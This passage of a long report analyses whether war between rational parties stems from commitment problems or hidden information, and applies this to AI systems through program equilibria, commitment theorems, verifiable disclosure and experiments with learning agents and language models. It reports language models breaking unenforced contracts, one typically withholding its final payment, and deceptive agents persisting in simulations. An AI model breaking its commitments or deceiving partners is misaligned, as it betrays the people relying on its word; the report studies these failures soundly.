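The result is also weaker when side 2's cost can take many values. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and both sides value a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. With binding offers, side 1 demands 0.7 and the chance of war is 40%. When side 1 can take offers back, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which it demands 0.65 and the chance of war is 44%. Fey and colleagues show that such differences vanish as the discount factor, here 0.9, approaches 1, if we set aside equilibria in which every type of side 2 turns down reasonable offers. Side 1's inability to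 commit to its offers can therefore add some wars, but most of the risk exists even when offers are binding.

The discussion so far concerns hidden costs. When strength is hidden instead, a side that discovers its opponent is weak expects more from fighting, so it may want to abandon a settlement it would otherwise have kept.

Fearon's draft *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007) gives commitment a larger role. Fearon asked why the parties to nearly every war spend long periods fighting without making serious offers. In the model, a government bargains with rebels without knowing how strong they are, and it can't commit not to offer worse terms once they reveal how strong they are by accepting an offer. This "ratchet effect" can make it harder for the government to use offers to tell weak rebels from strong ones. Fey and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the battles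 in Fearon's model, which can reveal how strong the rebels are whenever a period passes without a deal.

Fearon's model fits the unification thesis better than theirs, because we can identify the missing promise and who would break it. But if the government had known the rebels' type from the start, it would have learned nothing from their accepting an offer, so better information would remove this commitment problem too.

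### A mediator who cannot enforce anything

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares an arbitrator with a mediator in disputes where strength is hidden. Both hear each side's claim about its strength in private. The arbitrator then imposes terms, while the mediator can only recommend them, and either side may reject the recommendation and fight. In this model, the best mediator keeps the peace exactly as often as the best arbitrator.

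In the strong/weak example with even odds of being strong, the best binding contract gives a strong side 0.75 when it settles with a weak one, the same as it would get by fighting. Neither side gains by walking away from these terms, so they don't need to be enforced. The chance of war is 62.5% whether or not the contract is binding.

Enforcement looks more useful when strong sides are common. Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.8, and war still costs each side 0.05. Applying Hörner and colleagues' formulas gives these terms for the best arbitrator:

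| Pair | How often they meet | Chance of war | Terms if they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak sides | 4% | 0% | 0.5 each |
| One strong, one weak | 32% | 0% | 0.675 to the strong side |
| Two strong sides | 64% | 62.5% | 0.5 each |

The overall chance of war is 40%. But a strong side that receives 0.675 can work out that its opponent is weak. Without an enforcer, it would attack because it could get 0.75 by doing so.

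The mediator avoids this problem by sometimes hiding from the strong side that its opponent is weak. When a strong side meets a weak one, the mediator recommends 0.75 for the strong side 70% of the time and an even split the other 30%, so the strong side's average share is 0.675. The mediator also recommends an even split when two strong sides settle, so a strong side that hears this recommendation can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak.

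The chance that the strong side faces a weak opponent and hears "even split" is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The chance that it faces a strong opponent and hears the same is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. So once it hears "even split", the probability that its opponent is weak is 0.06 / 0.36 = 1/6. War is then worth 1/6 × 0.75 + 5/6 × 0.45 = 0.5, the same as the even split, and the strong side accepts.

Hörner and colleagues also studied direct talks, in which the two sides announce their strength. A weak side that admits its weakness then always gets 0.25 against a strong opponent, so it is more tempted to bluff. To deter bluffing, two sides that both claim to be strong have to fight more often, 89% of the time in this example.

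| Procedure | Can someone enforce the terms? | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator | Yes | 40% |
| Mediator who keeps the reports secret | No | 40% |
| Direct talks, at their best with honest reports | No | 57% |
| Each side can see the other's strength | No | 0% |

Giving the mediator the power to enforce a settlement prevents no wars in the model, but changing who learns what can prevent many. This is strong evidence against the view that these wars happen because nobody can enforce a settlement. It does not address the argument about early commitment, because both sides in the model already know their own strength.

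The equivalence between mediator and arbitrator holds only if the mediator is impartial and keeps each side's reports confidential. In the model, the mediator also has no information of its own and no money to subsidise a deal.

The most demanding condition is that the mediator can commit to quitting. When both sides claim to be strong, the mediator must often end the talks, even though both would accept an even split at that point. A mediator who always looked for a deal would give weak sides no reason to be honest, and Hörner and colleagues argue that such a mediator would do no better than direct talks. The model therefore still needs a binding commitment, in this case by the mediator to let some wars happen. Even with that commitment, the risk of war is 40%.

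Mediation's advantage over direct talks also depends on what information is hidden. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from private meetings when the hidden information concerned costs. People also may not behave as the theory requires. In a laboratory test of this kind of mediation, participants were more honest with the mediator than with each other, but they did not reach peace more often, even when a computer made the best possible recommendations.

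### When power is shifting as well

When a dispute involves both hidden information and a power shift, the remedy for one can work against the remedy for the other. In many models of war with hidden information, fighting eventually brings peace because it shows each side how strong the other is. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) adds a power shift to such a model and finds that learning through fighting can prolong a war. A settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts, and a side's aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong.

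A change to the earlier example of preventive war shows how accurate information can cause war. The declining side could get 5.6 by attacking now. Suppose it thinks the rising side's later chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5. Waiting is worth at most 4.96 in the first case and 6.4 in the second, or 5.68 on average, so the declining side is willing to wait. If a spy then reports the true figure, the chance of war rises from zero to one half, because the declining side attacks if the figure is 0.7.

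The commitment problem was there even without the spy. A side that will reach 0.7 could never have credibly promised to restrain itself, and the declining side stayed at peace only because it didn't know which opponent it had. Better information would therefore not remove the commitment problem in Wolford and colleagues' model. It helps if it shows that the opponent will stay manageable, but otherwise it gives the declining side a reason to keep fighting.

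Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about power shifts that a state causes deliberately, such as by building a new weapon. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from such military investments. If the other side can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the investment and there is peace. If the other side can't see it, the investor may hope to finish the weapon before the other side can respond, and the other side may attack because it suspects an investment. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

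The numbers from the preventive war example also illustrate this. Suppose the weaker side gets 0.34 of the income in every period, worth 3.4 in total, and its chance of winning a war stays at 0.3 unless it builds a weapon, which costs it 1 and raises that chance to 0.7 from the next period.

- If the stronger side sees the work begin, it attacks, because war is worth 5.6 to it and waiting less than 5. The weaker side is left with 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, so it doesn't build.
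- If the work is invisible, the weaker side gets 0.34 now and at least 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.04 later. After paying for the weapon it has 4.38, which is more than 3.4, so it is tempted to build.

The stronger side knows about this temptation. It expects 6.6 from continued peace if there is no weapon but at most 4.62 if there is one. It therefore prefers to attack once it puts the chance of a secret programme above about one half, and it may attack a side that has built nothing.

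Better information removes the commitment problem when it lets the stronger side catch the weaker side building weapons in time to punish it. The weaker side's promise not to build then becomes credible. Neither side needs a new way to bind itself, but the threat to attack must be believable, and inspectors must find the work before it is finished. Inspections would do much less about a rival whose economy is simply growing faster, because there is no decision to deter.

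Which problem reduces to the other depends on the case. Some wars that seem to result from commitment problems happen only because one side can't observe what the other is doing. In those cases the commitment problem reduces to an information problem, which is the reverse of what the unification thesis claims.

### Laboratory evidence

Researchers can hold information fixed in an experiment, which they can't do with historical cases. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) used an experiment to test preventive war, with 72 students split evenly between two treatments. In anonymous pairs, they divided a prize worth one dollar in each period. Player A proposed a division, and player B could accept it or force a lottery for the prize in this and all later periods, which cost each player 20 cents. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 after that. Both players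 knew all of these rules and odds.

The treatments differed in how likely the game was to continue after each period. If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost and δ is the chance that the game continues, B should reject any first offer when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With a 70% chance of continuing, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should reject even an offer of the whole prize. With a 30% chance, the left side is negative, so A should offer 0.73 and B should accept. A longer future makes conflict more likely because B has more to lose from A's later strength.

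Each student played against the 11 others in the session, and then they all did so again. These are the shares of first offers that B rejected in the second run, when everyone had some experience:

| Size of the first offer | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The differences go in the predicted direction, but the difference is only weakly significant for all offers, while it is clear for offers of at least 0.7. The theory predicts rejection rates of 0% and 100%, and the observed rates were far from both. A's low offers, which averaged 0.63 instead of 0.73, explain some of the rejections in the 30% treatment. In the first run, the rejection rates over all offers were nearly equal, at 55% and 54%, so people seem to have needed practice to see the danger in a later power shift.

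McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, independently ran an experiment based on a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. Together these results are fair evidence that a commitment problem can cause conflict when neither side is hiding anything, which counts against Gartzke's attempt to trace war to uncertainty. They don't show whether hidden information is itself a commitment problem, because the experiments included no hidden information.

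In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) ran randomised experiments with a crisis bargaining game, varying both whether agreements were enforced and the information conditions. The commitment problem significantly increased conflict, but hidden information had no significant effect. Quek also tested three kinds of enforcement, and all reduced conflict.

Because hidden information had no effect in this experiment, the result is less useful for testing the unification thesis and weaker support for commitment than it may seem. Testing whether a binding promise can stop wars caused by hidden information requires an experiment in which hidden information causes some wars. The null result also doesn't show that hidden information is a weak cause of war in general. In theory, its effect depends on the cost of war, how much the types differ and who makes the offers, so an experiment with different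 parameters could well find an effect.

In Quek's tests of costly signals, senders behaved roughly as predicted but receivers did not. This suggests another reason why information might matter less in the laboratory than in theory.

Historical cases can't easily settle the question. Quek also studied wars in East Asia and found support for the commitment problem, but left hidden information out of the historical comparison. Every crisis involves some hidden information, so researchers have no cases without it for comparison, and they can never know everything each government withheld.

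Experiments with students are best at showing whether a change in incentives moves behaviour in the predicted direction. Participants are randomly assigned to versions that otherwise share the same rules, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to have another cause. Tingley saw no clear reason to expect non-students to respond in the opposite way, but suggested testing military officers, who may have more experience of shifting power.

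We can't infer from these experiments how often states go to war for either reason. Losing 20 cents is very different from losing a city, and a student who rejects an offer out of annoyance loses very little. People also bring habits of fairness and trust into the laboratory. In the experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, for example, most losers accepted the result of a coin toss that they were free to ignore. Governments have advisers and time to deliberate, so they might behave more as the theory predicts. But they also have to estimate the odds, which the students could read on a screen.

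A more direct test of the unification thesis would vary when people can commit. Pairs would play the strong/weak game. Some pairs could sign a binding even split before learning their strength, and others only afterwards. The theory predicts that the first group will always sign and never fight, while strong players in the second group will refuse to sign. If the two groups fought equally often, that would count against the argument from early commitment, at least as a description of how people behave.

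## The case for binding commitment as the capability AI systems most need

States have few ways to bind themselves, and most models of war describe what happens when they cannot. Engineers might be able to build AI systems that can bind themselves. If every cause of war between rational parties is a commitment problem, a reliable way to make binding commitments would address all of them, so anyone who wants to prevent war between AI systems should work on that capability first.

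The case for binding commitment doesn't depend on every rationalist cause of war reducing to a commitment problem. In the strong/weak example, hidden information would have led to war, but an even split signed in advance avoided it. Someone who regards hidden information as a separate cause can still accept that the early commitment prevented war. The remaining question is whether AI systems could make such commitments, and make them early enough.

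### What an AI system would have to bind itself to

The earlier examples show what each commitment would involve and how strong the temptation to break it would be:

| Obstacle to peace | The system binds itself to | Payoff from breaking its word | Payoff from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible good | accept the result of a draw | 0.48 or 0.32 for the loser | 0 |
| First-strike advantage | not attack first | 0.52 | 0.50 |
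| Power shift | take only 0.34 a period after it grows stronger | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Hidden strength | keep an even split fixed before it learned its strength | 0.60 if strong | 0.50 |

The draw is the simplest case, because the system has to accept a single result and both sides know beforehand what the loser could gain by fighting. Two programs could run the draw themselves. Each would commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the two numbers together would decide the winner, so neither could control the result.

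Restraint after a power shift is much harder. The promise has to last as long as the system is stronger, and the penalty for attacking would have to exceed 2.2, the difference between 5.6 and 3.4. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the similar problem of whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, since new leaders may take over or the same leaders may become more aggressive once they can dominate everyone else.

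Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power, and more feasible if its adversaries are unsure. They distinguish signals, which leave a state worse off if it breaks a promise, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. A binding commitment in software would be an attempt at a foreclosure guarantee.

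The rule for hidden strength is easy to state, but the system has to adopt it before anyone involved knows how strong the system will be.

### Why software might succeed where states fail

A government that signs a treaty can still break it, because its leaders keep deciding whether to comply. A program's code can settle in advance what it will do in each situation. This would make its commitment binding if the other side could read the code and knew that it controlled the weapons and that nobody could change it. If Fearon's two gunslingers could bind themselves this way, they would not need a sheriff, because neither could shoot the other in the back.

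Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that sustains long-term cooperation. In this respect an AI agent is worse placed than a state, which still has to deal with its neighbours after breaking a treaty.

### A program that holds back only if the other does

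In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how readable code can make a conditional promise credible. In his model, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other's text before it acts. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

In the first-strike example, where the first striker wins 65% of the time, each side gets 0.50 from peace and 0.40 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 0.52 and leaves the other with 0.28, so both attack.

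Now suppose both sides submit a program that holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. The texts match, so both hold back and each side gets 0.50. If one side submits a different program in the hope of getting 0.52, the texts no longer match and the other program attacks. The side that switched then gets 0.40 at best, so neither side has a reason to switch.

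Comparing program texts is brittle, since one extra space would start a war between two sides that both wanted peace. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more flexible program, which cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two differently written programs can pass this test. If its proof system proves only true statements, the program also can't be tricked into cooperating with a program that attacks it.

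The outcome is less obvious when this program meets a copy of itself, because each holds back only if it finds a proof that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that both hold back if the maximum proof length is large enough. If a short enough proof that both hold back existed, both programs would find it and hold back, which would make the proven statement true. The logician Martin Löb proved, roughly, that if a proof system can establish that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement.

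Readable code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, because neither side gains by holding back alone. Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibrium a population would reach by simulating eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, with the programs that earned more becoming more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation when the programs could identify each other exactly.

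The programs then received only partial information about each other. In one version, a program cooperated if it assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. No population reached full cooperation when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, but every population did at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed full information.

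What the information reveals also matters. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so in the first-strike example both sides would attack.

These toy programs are far from real AI systems such as large neural networks, a gap Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge. Searching for the proofs is computationally impractical, so they worked out the programs' behavior without running the searches. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of another agent's code. That is more practical, but a model can misread code, so its reading provides weaker assurance than a proof.

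### What the commitment folk theorem guarantees

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves much more generally that conditional commitments can sustain every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs in any two-player game. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them through some combination of actions, perhaps using a random draw, and individually rational if neither player gets less than it could secure whatever the other did. The commitments are also voluntary, in the paper's sense that each player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

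In the first-strike example, each side can secure 0.40 by attacking, so the theorem covers peace at 0.50 each, war at 0.40 each, and some lopsided deals. In one such deal, a random draw would give side 1 a 45% chance of striking while side 2 held back, so side 1 would get about 0.51 and side 2 only 0.40. The players still have to settle on one of these outcomes, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

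The theorem assumes that the commitments are binding and that each can depend on the other. Kalai and colleagues' model avoids the circularity of a chain of promises that each depend on the next, which might never settle on an action. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises the practical objection that the players have to reveal their commitment strategies and may be unable or unwilling to do so.

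The theorem also leaves out hidden information. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) observe that research on commitment between transparent programs had neglected this source of waste, and they propose devices that can disclose information as well as commit.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges 2013) extends the result to players who have already learned their types. If they commit only then, conditional promises can achieve exactly those payoffs that are feasible, give no type a reason to pose as another, and give every type at least what it could secure alone. These same conditions made guaranteed peace impossible in the strong/weak example, so the chance of war there remains at least 62.5%. Even an AI system with a perfect commitment device could not lower the chance below that if it committed only after learning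 its strength.

### Rules that developers install in advance

AI systems might avoid this limit because someone designs them. States rarely agree on terms before they know their strength, but a developer can set a system's rules before it exists. Two developers could agree, for example, that their systems will divide any disputed good evenly. This proposal is an inference from the strong/weak example, and neither Forges nor Kalai and colleagues make it.

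Both developers would accept an even split before either knew how strong its system would be, and a system that turned out to be strong could not abandon that rule.

The obstacle is that developers may already know a lot about their systems, since they know how much computing power they have bought and how well earlier versions performed. Suppose each developer runs a private test. After a good result, its system has a 70% chance of being strong, and after a bad one, 30%. A developer with a good result expects 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51 from war, so it refuses an even split. No other rule can guarantee peace, because a developer with a bad result could pose as one with a good result. Each developer would therefore have to expect at least 0.51 whatever its result, for a total of 1.02 from a good worth 1.

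A developer would still accept an even split if it were less than two thirds sure that its system would be strong. Developers can therefore have some idea of how strong their systems will be when they agree on the rule, but they should agree before they have informative test results. Waiting until just before deployment may be too late, because by then a developer has usually trained and tested its system thoroughly.

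A developer that supplies the same system to many clients may be better placed. If its system could end up on either side of a dispute, the developer has little reason to favour the strong side, and an even split saves its clients a combined 0.10 in every dispute. But clients may know their own strength, and a strong client that expects 0.60 from fighting would look for a supplier whose system has no such rule. The arrangement is stable only if clients can't easily switch or all suppliers install the same rule.

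### Experiments with learning agents and language models

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* reports experiments with agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses its own action. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect when there was no joint commitment. Agents that learned independently with no commitment stage ended up defecting.

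Another game in the paper resembles a dispute over an indivisible good. In any round, one agent can gain 2 while the other loses 1, or both can get nothing. No agreement about a single round benefits both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round. Fearon suggested taking turns as a remedy for indivisibility, and here it worked because neither agent could back out after its own turn to gain.

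*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models. The models played four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect. To form a contract, the models proposed payments that depended on each player's actions, voted on the proposals, and then chose whether to accept the winner. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and defecting against a cooperator gives 3, a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 2 removes the temptation, because defecting then brings only 1.

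With mediation, each player could delegate its choice to a mediator. Everyone knew the mediator's plan, which made its action depend on who else had delegated. Delegating in this way is a form of conditional commitment, which the mediators in Hörner and colleagues' model can't provide because they can only recommend terms.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

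| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch to more successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with a longer record of past play | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with a shorter record | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

This is good evidence that language models can use binding commitments when someone provides them. But repeated play, which requires no binding commitment, did nearly as well after users switched. The advantage of commitment should be clearest when repetition can't help, such as when one side could end the relationship by winning a war.

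Wyse and colleagues tested whether the way a contract is written matters. Pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares and had to pay for each square with a chip of the same colour. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract nothing enforced the promises, and the models broke 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for one model to 94% for another. Across 80 boards and six models, pairs earned 77% of the maximum joint score without a contract and 89% with contracts that ran as code.

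Natural-language contracts did much worse than coded ones. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language one. The natural-language contracts were also binding, because another model interpreted them at each move and the agreed payments then went through automatically. The main difference was that players with these contracts arranged fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they believed the contract already covered them. A binding promise can therefore make things worse if the parties misunderstand what it covers.

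Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict from a program's code whether it would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent. The best model was right for 88% of 239 programs, which had been stripped of names that hinted at their behavior. In a second experiment, a language model wrote programs that could read each other's code, and revised them over ten rounds. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round, and much less later.

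Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated competition between agents with different instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative agents and deceptive agents each formed a stable population. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that maximised their own score took over. Readable code was not enough to ensure cooperation here, but the agents could replace their programs after every round, so the code committed them only briefly.

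The experiments described so far show that commitment helps with social dilemmas, which almost everyone in the debate over the causes of war already accepts. None of the experiments involved hidden information about the players' types.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) did include hidden information. A customer and a supplier negotiated a contract for several weeks of deliveries. Only the customer knew its budget and how much it valued the goods, and only the supplier knew its costs and how uncertain its supplies were. Three recent language models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, so hidden information rarely prevented a deal.

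Keeping the deal was the bigger problem, because nothing enforced the contracts. When the models faced a partner that complied as long as they did, they broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The model with the highest rate typically received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. When Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to break contracts first or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 3% and 13%.

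This suggests that commitment matters even among parties with secrets. But Sajja and colleagues didn't compare binding contracts with non-binding ones, or hidden information with open information, so they didn't test whether commitment solves the problem of hidden information. The models also knew their own private information before they negotiated, so none of them could commit before learning it. About 15% of the contracts left at least one party worse off than no deal, and perfect enforcement would have held that party to the contract.

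*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies models that bargain while each hides the worst price it would accept. A much more direct test would add a binding agreement at different stages of such a game, before or after each model learns its limit.

### What could hold a commitment in place

In most of these experiments, the environment enforces promises automatically, by carrying out the promised action or transferring the points. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to build a way to enforce them.

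Trusted hardware can hold a secret key and release it only to a program with a particular digital fingerprint. If a weapon responds only to that key, a side that removes the restraint from its program can no longer use the weapon. The same mechanism would bind a side to a threat as firmly as to a promise. Its weakness is that the owner possesses the chip and has time to break it open. A commitment to restraint after a power shift would have to withstand an owner that is becoming steadily more capable.

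An automated contract could hold both sides' deposits and pay out under fixed conditions. If it held the bonds for a lottery over the indivisible territory, no banker would have to resist pressure to return the money. But the program would need reliable evidence that an attack had happened, and it could take only what the parties had deposited. Money is also a poor bond for a system whose owner expects to become vastly richer. Patell and Guest place escrow arrangements among their more speculative options.

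A developer could retrain a system that had promised restraint, or build a second system that had promised nothing. The commitment would therefore have to cover successors and copies, and bind the developer as well. But a rule that nobody can change is dangerous if it contains a mistake. One compromise is to require both sides to approve any change. In the strong/weak example, a strong side would ask to be released from the even split, and a weak side would refuse because it would expect 0.30 from war, compared with 0.50 from the split. If the rule harmed both sides, they would agree to fix it. However, each side could also block repairs to the other's system, including urgent safety repairs.

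Even an unbreakable commitment by an AI system covers only what the system controls. A government whose AI system has promised not to attack can still send human pilots. Such commitments are more convincing in disputes over money, computing power or access to data, where software often controls both the disputed resource and the means of taking it.

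## The case for verifiable disclosure between AI systems

Two AI systems that already know their own strength can't guarantee peace in the strong/weak example, however firmly they bind themselves, but they could if each saw how strong the other was. Governments rarely show a rival everything they have, but an AI system consists of code and data that another party could in principle read. AI systems might therefore be better than states at verifiable disclosure, revealing hidden information in a form the other side can check.

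Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that avoiding conflict takes both credible commitment and disclosure, and that some conflicts would remain even between systems with both abilities. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

### Conflicts that neither ability prevents

Clifton and colleagues build on Fearon's framework. They ask why AI systems that maximise expected value would end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than some other, and they give three main causes:

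- A party has hidden information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and can't or won't disclose it.
- The parties can't commit to a peaceful settlement. This covers preventive war, and also the holy site that two countries would share out by lot if the loser could be trusted to concede.
- The parties miscoordinate. Each wants a peaceful settlement, but they aim at different ones, as when each binds itself to accept no less than 0.6 of the same good.

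Hidden information and inability to commit are separate causes in this list, so it doesn't support the full unification thesis.

They also argue informally that the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. By the commitment folk theorem, some equilibrium wastes nothing if nobody is hiding anything and the parties can make conditional commitments and draw lots. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the parties must be hiding something, or be unable to commit or to draw lots over an indivisible good. Even if an efficient equilibrium exists, they can miss it because each is wrong about what the other will do. One implausible case is a party that refuses all cooperation because it fears its opponent punishes cooperators.

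Parties that could commit and disclose perfectly could still fail to coordinate, because a party sometimes has to choose its commitments before it knows what others will commit to. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, conclude that the two abilities "help, but aren't sufficient". *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) focuses on this failure, in which programs can read each other's code and still don't coordinate.

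A party may also lose nothing by fighting, for example because it wants to harm its opponent. Clifton and colleagues think such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder versions make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. In the report's first example, the bargaining range ran from 0.4 to 0.6. If each side counted each unit its opponent got as a loss of half a unit, the range would shrink to about 0.47 to 0.53. Training that rewards an AI system for beating its opponents, instead of for doing well, could produce such preferences.

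### When each side can check the other's strength

If both sides in the strong/weak example can prove their types, they can always settle at their true odds. Equals split evenly, and a strong side facing a weak one gets 0.8.

| | War | Best binding contract, types hidden | Settlement, types proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong side expects | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| A weak side expects | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
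| Chance of war | 100% | 62.5% | 0% |

A strong side has good reason to disclose its strength. Suppose opponents assume that any silent side is weak. A strong side that stayed silent would be offered 0.5 by a weak opponent and 0.2 by a strong one. It would do better to reject both offers and fight, which would get it 0.60 on average, but it can get 0.65 by proving its strength. A weak side gets 0.35 whether it admits its weakness or stays silent. Every strong side therefore discloses, and opponents are right to assume that a silent side is weak.

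The same thing happens when there are many grades of strength. The strongest sides disclose, so a silent side can be second strongest at best. The second-strongest sides then gain by disclosing too, and so on down to the weakest, who gain nothing by it. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. Where it works, the option to disclose is enough to reveal every side's strength.

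However, both sides need to be open to inspection. If an inspector could reveal only one side's strength, a weak opponent could still pose as strong, and even the best binding contract would leave a 25% chance of war.

Disclosure does not help in the preventive war example, where the declining side attacks because it already knows how strong its rival will become. It also does not help with the draw for an indivisible territory or the 65% first-strike advantage, because nobody is hiding anything in those examples either.

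### Why a party might keep its secret

Some parties would be unable to prove what they know. Clifton and colleagues suggest that a very complex system's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that only expensive simulations could reveal it. AI systems might also become able to start destructive wars before they can build successors that others can inspect. Even systems that could build such successors might delay if the work is slow and a rival would pull ahead in the meantime.

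Unravelling breaks down if some strong sides can't prove their strength. Suppose half of them can't. A silent side is then weak with probability 2/3, and a strong side that faces one expects 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.45 = 0.65 from war. It won't accept an even split, so two silent sides face the original problem again.

Other parties could disclose but would gain nothing by it. In the unknown-cost example, side 1 makes the only demand. If the low-cost type proves its cost of fighting, side 1 lowers its demand from 0.8 to 0.6 and there is no war. But the low-cost type gets 0.4 whether or not it proves its cost, because side 1 keeps all the savings from avoiding war. If providing proof reduced its payoff even slightly, it would stay silent, and the chance of war would still be 30%. Side 1 could change this by promising in advance to demand only 0.58 from anyone who proves a low cost.

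Disclosure can also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that can't let inspectors measure its army without showing them where it is vulnerable. Suppose everyone knows that side 1 is weak, while side 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak. Side 2 has a weak point in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place raises side 1's payoff by 0.08 and lowers side 2's by 0.10. An attack on the wrong place lowers side 1's payoff by 0.12, so side 1 won't guess.

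Side 1 makes a single offer. Both types of side 2 would accept 0.75, which leaves side 1 with 0.25. Only the weak type would accept 0.45, but offering it gives side 1 an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.35. So side 1 offers 0.45, and the two sides fight whenever side 2 is strong.

A strong side 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors in. Side 1 would then offer 0.75, but it would also attack the weak point, leaving side 2 with 0.65. War is worth 0.75 to side 2, so it keeps the inspectors out.

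### Disclosure in exchange for a promise

Side 2 could instead disclose only if side 1 had bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to give side 2 a share of 0.77 if side 2 proves strong and 0.47 if it proves weak. There is then no war, and side 1 expects 0.38 instead of 0.35. Side 2 gets 0.77 instead of 0.75 if it is strong, and 0.47 instead of 0.45 if it is weak.

The promise would not work without the proof, because a weak side 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.77. This table gives the chance of war in three of the examples, assuming that the parties make any commitments after learning their own types:

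| | Commitment only | Disclosure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong/weak example | at least 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden strength with a weak point | at least 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Power shift | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Side 2 keeps its secret only because side 1 can't promise not to exploit the weak point, which gives the unification thesis some support. But even with a binding promise, some risk of war remains if nobody can check how strong side 2 is.

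Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* shows that players who already know their types can't use conditional commitments to reach payoffs that would tempt one type to pose as another. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this restriction disappears if the players can also disclose their types, so any feasible payoffs that give every type at least what it could secure alone can occur in equilibrium.

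The settlement at true odds gives strong sides 0.65 and weak sides 0.35, more than either could get from war. It is impossible under Forges's conditions, because a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong. With disclosure, the false claim would gain it nothing, because the opponent acts only on strength it has checked.

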